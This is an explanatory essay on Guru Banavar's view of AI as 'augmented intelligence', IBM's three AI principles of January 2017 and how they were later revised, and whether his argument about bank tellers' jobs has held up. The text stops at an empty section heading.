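# Guru Banavar on augmented intelligence and IBM's 2017 principles for AI

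## What Banavar meant by augmented intelligence, 2015 to mid-2016

Guruduth (Guru) Banavar is a computer scientist who led research on Watson, IBM's question-answering system, until April 2017. He and IBM preferred to call their kind of artificial intelligence (AI) "augmented intelligence", meaning systems that extend what people can do while people still set the goals and make the decisions. IBM made this view company policy in January 2017, when it published three principles for AI covering purpose, transparency and skills. Banavar had already set out much of the thinking behind them in interviews, a blog post, a journal article and a submission to the White House.

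### Banavar and Watson

Banavar spent the first half of his life in India. He earned a doctorate at the University of Utah and joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in 1995, according to the author notes to *I-athlon* (2016), by Adams, Banavar and Campbell. He first worked on programming languages, later directed IBM's research laboratory in India, and then became chief technical officer of Smarter Cities, an IBM programme that applied data analysis to city services. By 2015 he was IBM Research's vice president for cognitive computing, IBM's term for systems that learn from data, reason over it and interact in natural language. According to the biography in Stony Brook University's *Guruduth Banavar, PhD*, he was on the top executive team of Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive. He left IBM for Viome, which recommends food and supplements based on a customer's biology.

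Watson became famous in February 2011, when it beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then turned Watson into a set of cloud services that outside programmers could call from their own software. Some had little to do with answering questions, such as those that labelled images, converted speech to text, estimated a writer's tone or personality, or weighed trade-offs between options. IBM set up a separate health business, Watson Health, in April 2015.

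The idea of the computer as a partner was more than fifty years old by then. Santanam (2017), in *Augmented intelligence vs. artificial intelligence*, traces it to J.C.R. Licklider, who predicted in 1960 that the main intellectual advances would come from "men and computers working together in intimate association", and to Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 paper was on augmenting the human intellect. Both men assumed, as Banavar's argument does, that brains and computers are good at different kinds of problem, so a well-designed pair should do better than either alone.

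### How Watson answers a question

Before his 2017 Turing Lecture, Banavar explained the method in an interview with Martin Cooper for BCS, the British computing society. Watson works from a growing corpus, or body of text, which in medicine holds research papers and patient notes. When someone asks a question, several algorithms search the corpus for candidate answers. At a preset time limit, the system stops them all and gathers their results. It then uses several techniques to score each candidate for the accuracy of the inference behind it and the credibility of its sources. Watson returns a set of answers, each with a confidence level.

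The system can then give the answer with the highest confidence, as it did on television. In collaborative use, a person reads the top few answers and picks the strongest. Either way, the list contains only answers the algorithms found in time, so an answer with no evidence in the corpus cannot appear.

An invented case, with invented numbers, shows what the person adds. A doctor sees a patient with fatigue, fever and aching joints. Watson searches the literature and the patient's record and returns rheumatoid arthritis at 46%, lupus at 31%, Lyme disease at 14%, and rarer conditions at a combined 9%. On its own, Watson would answer "rheumatoid arthritis". But the patient has told the doctor that he spent the summer clearing brush in tick country, which isn't in his record. Suppose that such a summer is six times as common among patients with Lyme disease as among patients with any of the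 other conditions. If the doctor treats the confidence levels as probabilities, she can multiply Lyme disease's 14 by six to get 84, which raises the total from 100 to 170. Dividing by the new total puts Lyme disease at about 49%, arthritis at 27% and lupus at 18%, so she orders the Lyme test first.

Banavar told Alina Selyukh, who interviewed him for the American broadcaster NPR in October 2015, that a physician goes through the digitized data and also weighs social, cultural or historical facts about the patient that may never have been digitized. He called Watson a decision-support system, meaning software that offers options or evidence to a person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. This arrangement depends on the doctor knowing something that isn't in the record. Otherwise, she could only accept the system's first option or overrule it on a hunch.

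### The division of labour

A December 2015 post on IBM's blog contains the most explicit list of who does what. The byline is Steve Hamm's, but the "I" of the post is Banavar. He recalls writing a simple expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules to the facts of a case, while at school. It was meant to help his father, a judge in India, with compensation cases after car accidents, but he soon ran into the limits of such rules. According to an editor's note, the post draws on a talk Banavar was to give the next day at the Nobel Week Dialogue in Gothenburg. The views are therefore his, though some of the phrasing may be Hamm's. Slides under Banavar's own name, *The Future of Work in the Cognitive Computing Era*, share one of the post's themes, the losses caused by decisions made on incomplete information: "We pay a big price for not knowing".

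In the list given in *The Future of Knowledge Work* (Hamm, 2015), people contribute common sense, value judgments and self-direction, meaning the ability to choose their own goals. Machines contribute large-scale mathematics, pattern recognition and statistical reasoning. The promised gain was that the best professionals, "even Nobel Laureates", would get better and everyone else would move closer to their level. The main example was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It was meant to give an ordinary physician access to the medical literature and the expertise of the hospital's leading cancer specialists.

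A leading oncologist can check the machine's suggestions against her own knowledge, but a general physician who uses the system to borrow an oncologist's expertise is, by assumption, less able to tell when a suggestion is wrong. The post doesn't address this problem, even though the general physician was supposed to benefit most.

In the NPR interview, Banavar divided work between people and machines in much the same way. He described value judgments, common-sense reasoning and the creation of new artistic expression as "uniquely human". He assigned machines the work that people cannot do at all, especially finding patterns in more data than anyone could read or watch. IBM called data that no one ever looks at "dark data", and his example was video from the streets of New York, which might reveal a traffic problem at a particular intersection if somebody could go through it. The project that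 fascinated him most was drug discovery. A researcher is unlikely to come across an obscure experiment from another part of the world that is relevant to her own. Watson could make the connection, and he thought this might cut years of work to weeks.

### Why not imitate people?

Banavar described the whole history of artificial intelligence as an attempt to build machines that mimic humans, including their emotions, intuition and personal relationships. He told Selyukh that cognitive computing was about "complementing people". She objected that a machine has to be able to do what people do before it can complement them. He answered "yes and no". Some machine abilities, such as basic logic and arithmetic, overlap with people's, but he thought the most useful ones do not, and that a designer who aims to match human performance will miss them.

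His other reason was commercial. When Selyukh asked whether machines could ever acquire intuition or empathy, he declined to rule it out, because "many things that we said were implausible are no longer implausible". What mattered was IBM's "design point". The company designed its systems to do what people find hard, "because that's where we think the business value is". IBM was teaching Watson to recognise emotion in what people said or wrote. He agreed that whether Watson would ever feel emotion was a question for science fiction.

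This makes his position more modest than it can sound. Calling common sense "uniquely human" suggests that machines can never have it, but when pressed he fell back on what IBM had chosen to build. Such a choice can be sensible and still tell us little about what other companies will build or what IBM would do if imitation became profitable.

### Goals, supervision and responsibility

Selyukh also asked whether a human would always oversee AI's work. Banavar replied that a person has to supply the goal, because cognitive systems are "not self-directed like humans", and he did not believe anyone would build them to be. But once a system has its goal, he said, it can work toward it "without supervision".

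People therefore set the goal at the start and decide what to do with the result at the end, while the machine works on its own in between. This involves people less than the slogan of partnership suggests, and less than his later remark to Cooper that "these systems aren't autonomous" suggests. The two statements are consistent only if autonomy means choosing one's own goals. If it means acting for long stretches without anyone watching, the system in the NPR interview is autonomous.

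Banavar said that if Watson contributed to a wrong diagnosis, "the ultimate responsibility for the decision rests with the physician", because the doctor has information about the patient that Watson lacks and because regulation requires a doctor at the point of decision. The second reason applies only where such a rule exists. Many of the businesses to which IBM was selling Watson's services do not have licensed professionals who must sign off on decisions, as medicine does. In those businesses, his argument is no reason to stop the software from acting on its own top-ranked answer.

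He was less definite about rules for AI itself. Asked whether the field needed a code of ethics, he said that technologists should think about the ethical implications of their work every day, and that what matters with powerful technologies is how people use them. He looked to social pressure for anything stronger, and gave privacy as an example. Once a lot of data became available on the internet, activists insisted that privacy was a human right, and laws eventually followed, including HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records. He saw no difference between privacy and cognitive computing in this respect, and expected the same process to work for both.

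Erin Hahn and two colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory did see one. They described it in a comment to the government the following summer, which appears in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A manufacturer avoids liability for negligence by warning customers of foreseeable risks. But AI systems, they wrote, may behave in ways their creators did not foresee, and then the usual test cannot be applied. A rule of strict liability, under which the injured party need not prove fault, might fill part of the gap. Banavar's answer avoids the problem as long as a physician stands between the system and the patient. It is also slow, since on his account the law arrives after the technology is in use and enough people have objected to what it does.

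### The I-athlon

While Banavar was telling NPR that machines should not imitate people, he was also helping to design a new test of machine intelligence to replace the Turing test. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a human judge who converses with it takes it for a person. Banavar wrote the proposal for the new test with two IBM colleagues, Sam Adams and Murray Campbell, and it appeared in *AI Magazine* in spring 2016. Campbell had worked on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

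Adams and colleagues objected that the original test rewards deception, covers only language, takes a great deal of human effort to run, depends on the judges' opinions, and gives no good measure of partial progress. Their alternative is modelled on the Olympic decathlon, in which an athlete can win overall without winning any single event. They described 21 candidate events, including video understanding, planning, translation, reasoning under uncertainty and common-sense physics. Every event uses the same five-level scale, on which levels one to four correspond to levels of human proficiency and level five is superhuman. The organisers would establish the human levels by testing large numbers of people, probably on their phones.

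Software would generate and score the tests, an approach modeled on the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites ask visitors to read to show they are human. A program can produce endless new CAPTCHAs and make them harder by adding noise. In one video event, the program shuffles the frames of a clip and the contestant has to put them back in order within a time limit. The score depends on the fraction placed correctly, and masking or degrading frames makes the task harder. Adams and colleagues also wanted to stop anyone from winning with a "switch system", a bundle of narrow programs with a selector that assigns each event to the right one, so they recommended events that draw on a few abilities at once.

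The I-athlon suits Banavar's view very well in that it rewards rational behaviour, whether or not the behaviour looks human, and reserves its top level for what people cannot do. But it fits poorly with what he was telling journalists. Adams and colleagues wrote of a coordinated effort "toward achieving human-level AI in computer systems", and gave their ultimate goal as getting researchers to the core of "general machine intelligence". They wanted "broadly intelligent systems rather than narrow savants". Separate events also test common-sense physics, creativity and imagination, abilities that Banavar had put on the human side of his list.

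The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the article is a proposal to the whole research field, while the interviews concern the products IBM meant to sell. The article also has three authors, and one of them, Adams, had a declared interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. But Banavar put his name to the goal as well as the method, and a researcher who thinks general AI is the wrong target has little reason to design tests for it. He probably rejected imitation as a standard for judging machines and general AI as a product plan, but not general AI as a scientific aim. None of the 21 events requires a machine to make a value judgment or choose its own goal, two of the human abilities on his list. Even in the event called "initiative", the contestant organises a team of agents to achieve a goal but does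 not have to decide which goals are worth having.

### How far IBM shared the view

IBM was using much of this language before Banavar gave these interviews. John Kelly, the senior vice president who oversaw IBM Research, announced "the era of cognitive computing" in the preface to *Smart Machines*, his 2013 book with Steve Hamm. IBM counted this as the third era, after the tabulating machines of the first half of the twentieth century and the programmable computers that followed.

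In 2015 Kelly restated the case in a paper, and the Computing Research Association published a short version, *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*. He defined cognitive systems as ones that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". He wrote that these systems were probabilistic, unlike older, deterministic computers. They produced hypotheses and recommendations as well as numerical answers, and they could use the 80 percent of the world's data that is unstructured, such as ordinary text. He called the result "augmented intelligence". People would bring "self-directed goals, common sense, and ethical values", which is almost word for word Banavar's list. Because the two senior colleagues wrote such similar things in the same year, we can't tell who had the idea first, and it is safer to treat it as an idea shared within IBM than as Banavar's invention.

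Kelly and Banavar disagreed on some points. Kelly wrote that cognitive computing involved neither sentience nor autonomy, and he made no allowance for the unsupervised work that Banavar described to NPR. He also dismissed the Turing test as a measure of success and proposed return on investment, new markets, cures and saved lives instead, but within months Banavar published a successor to the test.

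The company's fullest public statement was an essay that Banavar submitted to the White House in the summer of 2016, listing himself as the contact. The White House (2016) had asked in June for advice on how the United States should prepare for AI, and it received 161 responses. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) limited each response to 2,000 words and set a deadline of July 22. The essay presents the company's views, and the submission doesn't show which sentences Banavar wrote.

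IBM described AI in it as "a partnership between people and machines", and said that it was building tools for particular tasks and industries. It called the risks "often overstated" and in any case manageable, and maintained that AI might move people to other work but would not replace jobs. The closing summary, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, went beyond what Banavar had told NPR in two ways. IBM urged policy makers to make cognitive systems "the main thrust to AI policy", in effect asking the government to organise its policy around IBM's own product category. It also predicted a gradual progression "from cognitive tool to assistant to collaborator to coach to mediator". A coach or a mediator does much more than give a professional a ranked list, and IBM did not explain how people would keep control of decisions as the systems took on these roles.

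Microsoft used similar language, telling the White House that it wanted machines to "augment and extend human abilities". The sharpest dissent came from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, which criticised a federal robotics programme for funding only robots that work alongside people. The center argued that this restriction excluded systems that could replace workers, and that replacement had historically brought greater economic benefits in the medium and long run. Where a machine can do a whole job well, keeping a person in it costs money, so advocates of augmentation have to show that the person adds enough to justify the expense. IBM would presumably have replied, as Banavar's list did, that people supply judgment which machines lack, but that reply depends on the list being accurate.

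On August 3, Banavar presented the submission on IBM's blog in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Banavar, 2016). He gave most weight to trust, which he had barely touched on in the NPR interview. He wrote that society would have to trust AI before it could benefit from it, and that people would come to trust it through experience, as they trust a cash machine to register a deposit or a car to stop when they brake: "we trust things that behave as we expect them to." In a passage of the submission that Samantha Ehlinger quoted in FedScoop's *Experts*, IBM also called for a system of best practices that would include "algorithmic accountability", respect for social norms and the protection of personal information, and said that it was already developing one with its partners. In September, Banavar published a paper on trust, *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*,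 in which he wrote that IBM was "guided by the term 'augmented intelligence'".

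## The trust paper of 2016 and IBM's three principles of January 2017

Banavar alone signed the September paper, though he wrote as "we at IBM" and ended with a list of what the company was doing about ethics. He set out what a company would have to do before people could trust its AI systems, under four headings: intent, algorithmic responsibility, embedded values and robustness. IBM published its three principles four months later. They address some of the same issues in far fewer words, but omit his demand that systems explain their answers.

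### Intent and algorithmic responsibility

On intent, Banavar thought a company should define what an AI system is for, and make sure that purpose is ethically acceptable, before development starts. He recommended making an ethics advisor's assessment part of product management, running extensive field tests for ethical problems before wide release, and giving users a permanent way to report such problems afterwards. He did not say whether the advisor could stop a product. He also wanted the industry to examine its customers' track records, including those of governments, because some customers could use an otherwise harmless product to do harm.

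Under algorithmic responsibility, he asked for algorithms to be "as transparent, or at least interpretable, as possible". A system should be able to explain, in terms people understand, how it interpreted its input and why it recommended a particular output, an ability now usually called explainability. He proposed giving every AI system an "explanation-based collateral system", a second program that displays the possible decision paths, the risks of each and the reasoning behind the recommendation. He said that health care, finance and law already had such systems, and that existing regulation determined what they must show. His examples were HIPAA and Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. He did not discuss the difficulty that a second program can give a plausible but inaccurate account of the first.

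Banavar wanted explanations mainly because of bias, which can enter through the training data or the algorithms that process it. He believed companies could manage bias, and that AI could even help remove it from decisions people already make. He also warned that a cautious system might be worth more than "highly confident but unreliable decision support".

### The ethics module

The part on embedded values is the most ambitious and the least certain. Banavar admitted that it was "not yet clear" which values machines should use or how to embed them. Researchers were still considering theories based on duty, consequences and virtue. He did think there were two main ways to embed values.

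In the top-down method, programmers write values into the system as fixed rules. This gives tight control, but rigid rules work badly in the uncertain and changing situations for which people want AI. In the bottom-up method, the system learns values by watching people. He mentioned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. The program may misread the behaviour or learn from unrepresentative data.

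Banavar proposed combining the two in an "ethics module". Programmers would start with coded rules from the professional ethics of fields such as medicine and finance, and the system would adjust them as it observed people at work. He expected every AI system to eventually need such a module. Programmers would adapt it to each profession through a standard interface, an "ethics API".

Banavar wrote that modules should keep up with people's "best practices", but software can't identify those by observation alone. Someone has to decide which practices are best, and he did not say who. For example, a hospital's scheduling software might have a coded rule that the sickest patients come first. Staff often move up patients who telephone repeatedly, and doctors sometimes move up a patient whose record makes her look healthier than she is. The doctors are using good judgement and the staff are giving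 in to pressure, but in the appointment book both look like departures from the rule. If the software learns from both, it will start favouring patients who telephone repeatedly, and if it learns from neither, it is back to rigid rules.

Robustness, the last heading, has the same problem. Banavar distinguished verification, which confirms that a system does its job, from validation, which confirms that it does nothing unwanted. Testers need to know what counts as unwanted to validate a system, and for this he referred them to the embedded values. He also expected some behaviour to emerge only after release, for example when a system combines data from previously separate sources. Validation therefore had to be continuous and "overseen by human beings". This was stricter than his position a year earlier, when he told Selyukh that a system with a goal could pursue it without supervision.

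### Bias and the cost of delay

Banavar wrote about trust again in *What it Will Take for Us to Trust AI* (2016), an article for the *Harvard Business Review* that IBM's blog carried on December 6. He now called recognising and minimising bias "the most urgent work". The data may be skewed, the people who select it may be biased, and a developer may write bias into the code, deliberately or not. He reported that most experts believed thorough testing could detect and reduce bias before release.

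He also went further on explanation. He thought a written report might not be enough, and that in many cases a system should explain itself in conversation, so that a person could dig as deep as necessary. IBM's design guidance *Explainability* later set much the same standard, saying that users should be able to ask why an AI is doing what it is doing "on an ongoing basis". He was more confident about values than in September, but less convincing. He wrote that inserting ethical values was "not as difficult as it sounds" because ethical systems are built around rules, just like algorithms, although three months earlier he had explained why rigid rules were not enough.

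Banavar ends the article by arguing that delay is "not an option", because people are harmed every day by not knowing what is wrong with a patient, where to find a natural resource, or what hidden risks the world economy faces. He compares knowledge with ignorance but doesn't consider error. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may not order the tests she would have ordered if she knew she didn't have the answer. Thorough testing also takes time, and the article has no advice for a company that has to choose between finishing its tests and releasing its product. Banavar does tell business leaders to include trust and accountability in their criteria for adopting AI, and to work with their suppliers to correct unwanted behaviour.

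### What IBM promised at Davos

Rometty presented the three principles on January 17, 2017, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Zillman (2017) reported in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* that she had outlined them to IBM's employees earlier that day. The full text is in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. The table lists each commitment in the text and what someone outside the company could check about it.

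| Principle | What IBM stated or promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | IBM will design its technology, products, services and policies to extend human capability, expertise and potential | Very little, since almost any useful tool extends what somebody can do |
| Purpose | Cognitive systems will not realistically become conscious or gain independent agency | Nothing about IBM's conduct, because this is a forecast, with no date and no test |
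| Purpose | The processes, products and services that contain these systems will and should stay under human control | Whether a person can stop or overrule a particular system, if its owner allows a look |
| Transparency | IBM will make clear when and for what purposes its solutions use AI | Whether a given product tells people that AI is at work |
| Transparency | IBM will make clear the major sources of data and expertise, and the training methods | Whether IBM has released this information for a given product, but not whether it is complete |
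| Transparency | Clients own their business models and intellectual property, and IBM will work with them to protect their data and insights | The terms of IBM's contracts, for anyone who can read them |
| Skills | IBM will help students, workers and citizens learn to use cognitive systems and do the new jobs that emerge | Whether courses exist and how many people take them, but there is no target to compare the figures with |

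IBM could easily have made its promises firmer, as it later did with the one on skills. It committed to training two million people in AI by 2026, a figure it repeated in a history of its ethics board (IBM, 2024). Outsiders can check whether IBM reached that number, but they had no way to check whether it had done enough to "help", as it first promised.

The forecast about consciousness is the oddest part of the text. IBM wrote that its position was "based not only on principle but also on science" and that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", but it cited no research. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and IBM did not define independent agency. If the phrase means choosing one's own goals, IBM's claim about what machines can become went further than Banavar had with Selyukh, when he doubted that anyone would build such systems.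 He had also been less categorical in the trust paper, which describes a self-aware machine as an extremely ambitious goal at a very early stage.

The words "will and should remain within human control" combine a prediction with a rule. The rule is needed only if people might lose control, and in that case the prediction is falsely reassuring. TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017) reports that Rometty put it more simply on stage, saying that "the human needs to remain in control of the system", and added that these systems would not have self-awareness or consciousness. The article places both remarks under transparency, though in the written text they belong under purpose.

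### Disclosure and explanation

In the transparency principle, IBM promises to tell people when AI is in use, what data it draws on and how its makers trained it. IBM does not promise to explain the system's individual decisions. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant would learn from disclosure only what every other applicant learns, which is that an AI system assessed her, that it was trained on the bank's past loans, and by what general method. From an explanation, she would learn that the system counted a missed payment against her, and she could object if she had in fact paid on time. A company could meet this principle by disclosing all its sources and methods, even if nobody could explain its system's individual decisions.

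Banavar had asked for the explanation in September and again in December. The January text also omits bias, which he had called the most urgent work six weeks before, as well as his ethics advisor, field tests and ethics module. IBM did now promise to tell people when they were dealing with AI, which the trust paper had not asked for. A short list of principles can't hold everything in a seven-page paper, so the omissions don't prove that IBM had rejected his ideas, but they do mean that nobody could use the principles to hold the company to those ideas.

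Other organisations were already asking for more than IBM was. In 2017 the magazine Baseline compared Rometty's principles with those of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, and found that the association's list covered the substance of hers. The association also asked for explanations of specific decisions.

The clause on clients' ownership looks out of place under transparency, because it is largely about what IBM will keep private. IBM had a fairly clear commercial reason to include it. It was selling Watson to companies that competed with one another, and Rometty told the Davos audience that they could combine decades of their own knowledge with industry data. A client would want to be sure that its knowledge did not help a rival. But the clause can conflict with the one before it. When the data behind a system belong to a client,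 IBM may be unable to describe them to the people the system judges, and the principles do not specify which promise comes first. They also don't specify to whom IBM will "make clear" its sources, so the client might be the only one to find out.

### Banavar's restatement

Banavar restated the principles in February 2017, in a HuffPost article published around the time of his Turing Lecture. He recommended them to any organisation that develops AI, so he reworded most of IBM's promises about itself as statements of what developers "should" do. Under purpose, he wrote that technology should augment human intelligence, "not replace it". Those last words were not in IBM's written principles, but the contrast had been drawn before. *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), a World Economic Forum press release about the Davos session, opened with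 it, and TechRepublic reported it from Rometty's talk.

He renamed Skills as Opportunity and made developers responsible for enabling people to benefit from the new economy. His version of transparency covers "all major sources of data" but omits training methods and clients' ownership. He also cut the sentences on consciousness and human control. He gave no reason, and he may have been shortening the text for a general reader. His version is closer to a standard that other companies could adopt, since they would no longer have to accept a forecast about machine minds.

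The article is also the best evidence of his connection with the principles. He wrote that "IBM has developed" them and that they had "forced my team to ask some new and difficult questions". His researchers were now considering "misuse" cases as well as use cases, and what level of "evidence-based explanations" would lead people to trust a system. He therefore interpreted one of the principles as requiring explanations, although its text doesn't include that requirement. His team also asked how a product could improve its users' skills without making those skills unnecessary, and whether training could be part of the product.

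No known source says that Banavar drafted the principles. IBM's announcement names no one, and IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*, a technical blog post from the same month that reproduces the text, says only that Rometty presented it. Banavar had published much of the thinking behind the principles, and he promoted them and applied them to his team's work. The remark that the principles "forced" new questions on the team suggests that they came from elsewhere in the company, but a co-author might have written the same thing.

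### How explainability came in and consciousness went out

Banavar left IBM in April 2017, and the later versions are the company's alone. In January 2018, Rometty wrote in the World Economic Forum's *We need a new era of data responsibility* that companies must explain why their algorithms make the decisions they do, and that if a company can't, "their products shouldn't be on the market". CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?* quoted an existing IBM policy in favour of ensuring that people understand how an AI system reached a conclusion.

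IBM then rewrote the principles. In a letter in its corporate responsibility report for 2017, it presented the "Principles of Trust and Transparency" as a formal set of guidelines. The principles are that AI should augment people's intelligence, that clients own their data and any insights from it, and that new technology must be "transparent and explainable". IBM's history dates these principles to 2018 and does not mention the three of January 2017. Hodac (2018), an IBM government-affairs executive, labels them Purpose, Ownership and Explainability in the slides *Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the slides have footers from October 2017, so IBM may have settled on the new wording that autumn, though the footers could be left over from an older presentation. Explainability therefore entered IBM's formal principles between February 2017 and 2018, more than a year after Banavar's paper if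 IBM's date of 2018 is right.

In the full text from Rometty's time as chief executive, IBM kept the three transparency promises of 2017 almost word for word and added two more. It promised to keep testing its systems for bias, which it said no one could ever eliminate completely, and to support policies that help people understand how a system reached its conclusion. Ownership became a separate principle. Skills, previously a principle of its own, moved under the purpose of AI, next to a statement that IBM did not believe in taxing automation as a substitute for investing in the workforce. The official text now included the words "not replace" but omitted the earlier sentences about consciousness, independent agency and human control.

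In January 2020 IBM treated disclosure and explanation as separate duties. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* lists "Don't hide your AI" and "Explain your AI" among the five requirements IBM wanted regulation to place on businesses.

IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a paper from the company's AI Ethics Board, contains the nearest thing to a successor to the 2017 sentence on consciousness. It describes current AI systems as having no conscience, not being sentient and not creating their own goals. This is a much safer statement than the 2017 one because it describes the systems of its time and makes no forecast. It also replaces the vague "independent agency" with goals, which Banavar himself had used as the dividing line.

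The same paper stretches the meaning of augmentation. It advises using AI to enhance human intelligence "rather than operating independently of, or replacing it", but it also describes an IBM product, AI Decision Coordination, that works out which decisions to give to software, to people or to both. At a European bank, clerks were overwhelmed by fraud alerts, and in one group of alerts only 0.1% were relevant. IBM's analysis concluded that the software should handle some decisions without routine human involvement, that clerks should telephone the customer in other cases, and that the most suspicious alerts could go to both clerks and fraud specialists. IBM acknowledged the paradox that letting AI decide alone "may actually augment human performance" by freeing people for work they do better. That may well be true of the bank as a whole, but if augmentation can include removing a person from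 a decision, the purpose principle rules out much less than it seemed to in 2017.

IBM also proposed ways to measure augmentation, which the 2017 text had lacked. Some, such as how quickly people learn new tasks, concern human ability, but others, such as cost savings, output and customer satisfaction, could improve just as much if the software replaced the staff. The paper uses the term "Shift-right Intelligence-augmentation" for cases where a tool makes one employee more capable and a colleague's tasks obsolete.

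Montgomery (2024), then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, repeated the three principles of 2018 in April 2024, and in 2026 IBM still had a version on its website, updated to mention watsonx, its newer AI platform. The site also carried a newer framework from the ethics board, which IBM has renamed the Responsible Technology Board. Under this framework, technology should augment human capabilities, rest on responsible data governance, and be open and transparent. The framework does not include the phrase "not replace" or the statement that clients own their data.

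IBM still calls for explainability but gives it less prominence. In 2024 it was one of the company's five "pillars" of trustworthy AI, alongside fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. The new framework has four pillars and includes explanations under transparency. Developers should design systems to provide them, along with "sufficient observability". That is milder than Rometty's view that unexplainable products should not be on sale. *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024), an IBM explainer that the company has since updated to cover the new framework, is stronger and still says that AI used for important decisions "must be explainable".

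The new framework makes no prediction about consciousness or independent agency. It lists "human agency" among the effects IBM considers when evaluating a technology. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, from the renamed board, keeps people responsible for decisions, even those an AI system supports.

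## Banavar on jobs and human-level machines, and what has happened since

IBM's principle on skills is based on the assumptions that AI will create new kinds of work and that people can learn to do it. Banavar had argued for the first assumption in the trust paper, and he did so again in his slides on the future of work and in the Turing Lecture, which he gave in London, Cardiff, Dublin and Belfast in February 2017. He also argued that specialised systems would bring most of the benefits of AI long before anyone built a machine with all human abilities.

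### Why he expected jobs to survive

The trust paper's short list of "myths" about AI begins with jobs. Banavar accepted that AI would "almost certainly redefine work in many industries", but expected it also to create new industries, companies and jobs, many of them hard to imagine so early. "Study after study", he wrote, had linked such advances to net job growth. He quoted only the OECD, which held that "the income generating effects of new technologies have proved more powerful" than their effects in displacing labour. The OECD's sentence begins with "Historically", so it describes earlier machines, and it applies to AI only if AI leaves people as much to do as earlier machines did.

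The slides, which are undated but cite work from 2016, show how an occupation might survive. One is headed "Occupations will restructure to meet elastic demand". Demand is elastic when a fall in price leads people to buy so much more that they spend more in total. When a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the service needs less labour and becomes cheaper. If customers then buy enough more of it, the occupation can stay the same size or even grow, and its members spend their time on the tasks the machine can't do.

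Banavar gave two examples, both credited to the economist James Bessen. The number of bank tellers kept growing after cash machines arrived, and tellers turned to managing customer relationships and investments. Licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, seemed obsolete three decades earlier, but their employment rose by 37% and their hourly wages by 24%.

A hypothetical bank has 100 branches with ten tellers each, or 1,000 tellers in total. Cash machines let it run each branch with seven, which would eliminate 300 jobs if nothing else changed. But branches are now cheaper to run, so the bank opens 50 more and employs 1,050 tellers. It would have needed at least 143 branches to avoid a net loss of teller jobs.

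The nurses are a weaker example. The slide doesn't name a technology that took over part of their work, so it is unclear what change their jobs survived. The slide also doesn't show whether the wage figure is adjusted for inflation. American prices more than doubled over those three decades, so a 24% rise before inflation would have been a large cut in real pay.

According to BCS's report of the lecture, Banavar conceded that many people would have to learn new skills to work alongside machines, and that it was "probable that many more menial jobs will go". The wording is the reporter's, but it goes further than IBM's statement to the White House seven months earlier that AI would not replace jobs. Murray Campbell, who designed the I-athlon with Banavar, had been blunter. Eadicicco (2016), in *IBM Researcher*, quotes him as saying that once everyone has a cognitive assistant, "we don't need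 as many people to do that particular job". He also expected new opportunities to replace the lost work.

Banavar proposed training for the people who lose out. In his slides, he presents P-TECH, a school programme that combines the last four years of American secondary school with two more years of technical education, and recommends that employers look at the skills a task needs rather than formal qualifications. He was less enthusiastic about sharing the gains directly. In January 2017 he signed the Asilomar principles, a set of 23 statements on AI from a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Under one of them, the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly". When Ariel Conn asked him about it for *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed but wanted to change the wording so that prosperity would be "available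 as an opportunity" to the broadest population. His wording could leave a displaced teller who can't use the opportunity with nothing, while the original would give them a share.

### What happened to the tellers

Banavar was right about the past. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table of US government survey data, shows that the number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, long after cash machines had become common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* attributes the rise to banks opening branches, where most tellers work. The same explanation follows from Bessen's argument.

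The number of tellers then fell. The bureau counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, including part-time ones, slightly fewer than the number of full-time tellers alone in 2007. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different statistical series. The bureau projects 294,500 teller jobs in 2035, a fall of 13%, while it expects employment in all occupations to grow by 3%.

The main cause is that banks are closing branches because customers now deposit cheques by phone and bank online. If the invented bank closes 60 of its 150 branches and still needs seven tellers in each of the others, it will have 630 tellers. When cash machines made branches cheaper, elastic demand protected tellers' jobs, but only as long as customers had no substitute for the branch.

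Tellers' work has continued to change, but the changes no longer protect the occupation. Newer cash machines can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and the bureau expects tellers to concentrate on "only the most complex customer service tasks". It expects this to reduce demand for tellers, because each one can serve more customers, whereas Banavar presented this kind of change in his slides as the way an occupation survives.

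Banks can shed 44,700 teller jobs over ten years without mass dismissals, largely by hiring fewer replacements. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. Hiring fewer replacements is easier on existing tellers than on school-leavers who would once have become tellers.

None of this refutes the trust paper's larger claim about net employment across the economy, since one occupation can neither prove nor disprove it. The projected 3% growth in total employment is consistent with Banavar's view, but it is a forecast and doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The teller figures do show that his favourite example described a stage that has since ended, mostly because of ordinary banking software. AI could end such a stage sooner if it can also learn the tasks that displaced workers move to.

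### What he said about human-level machines

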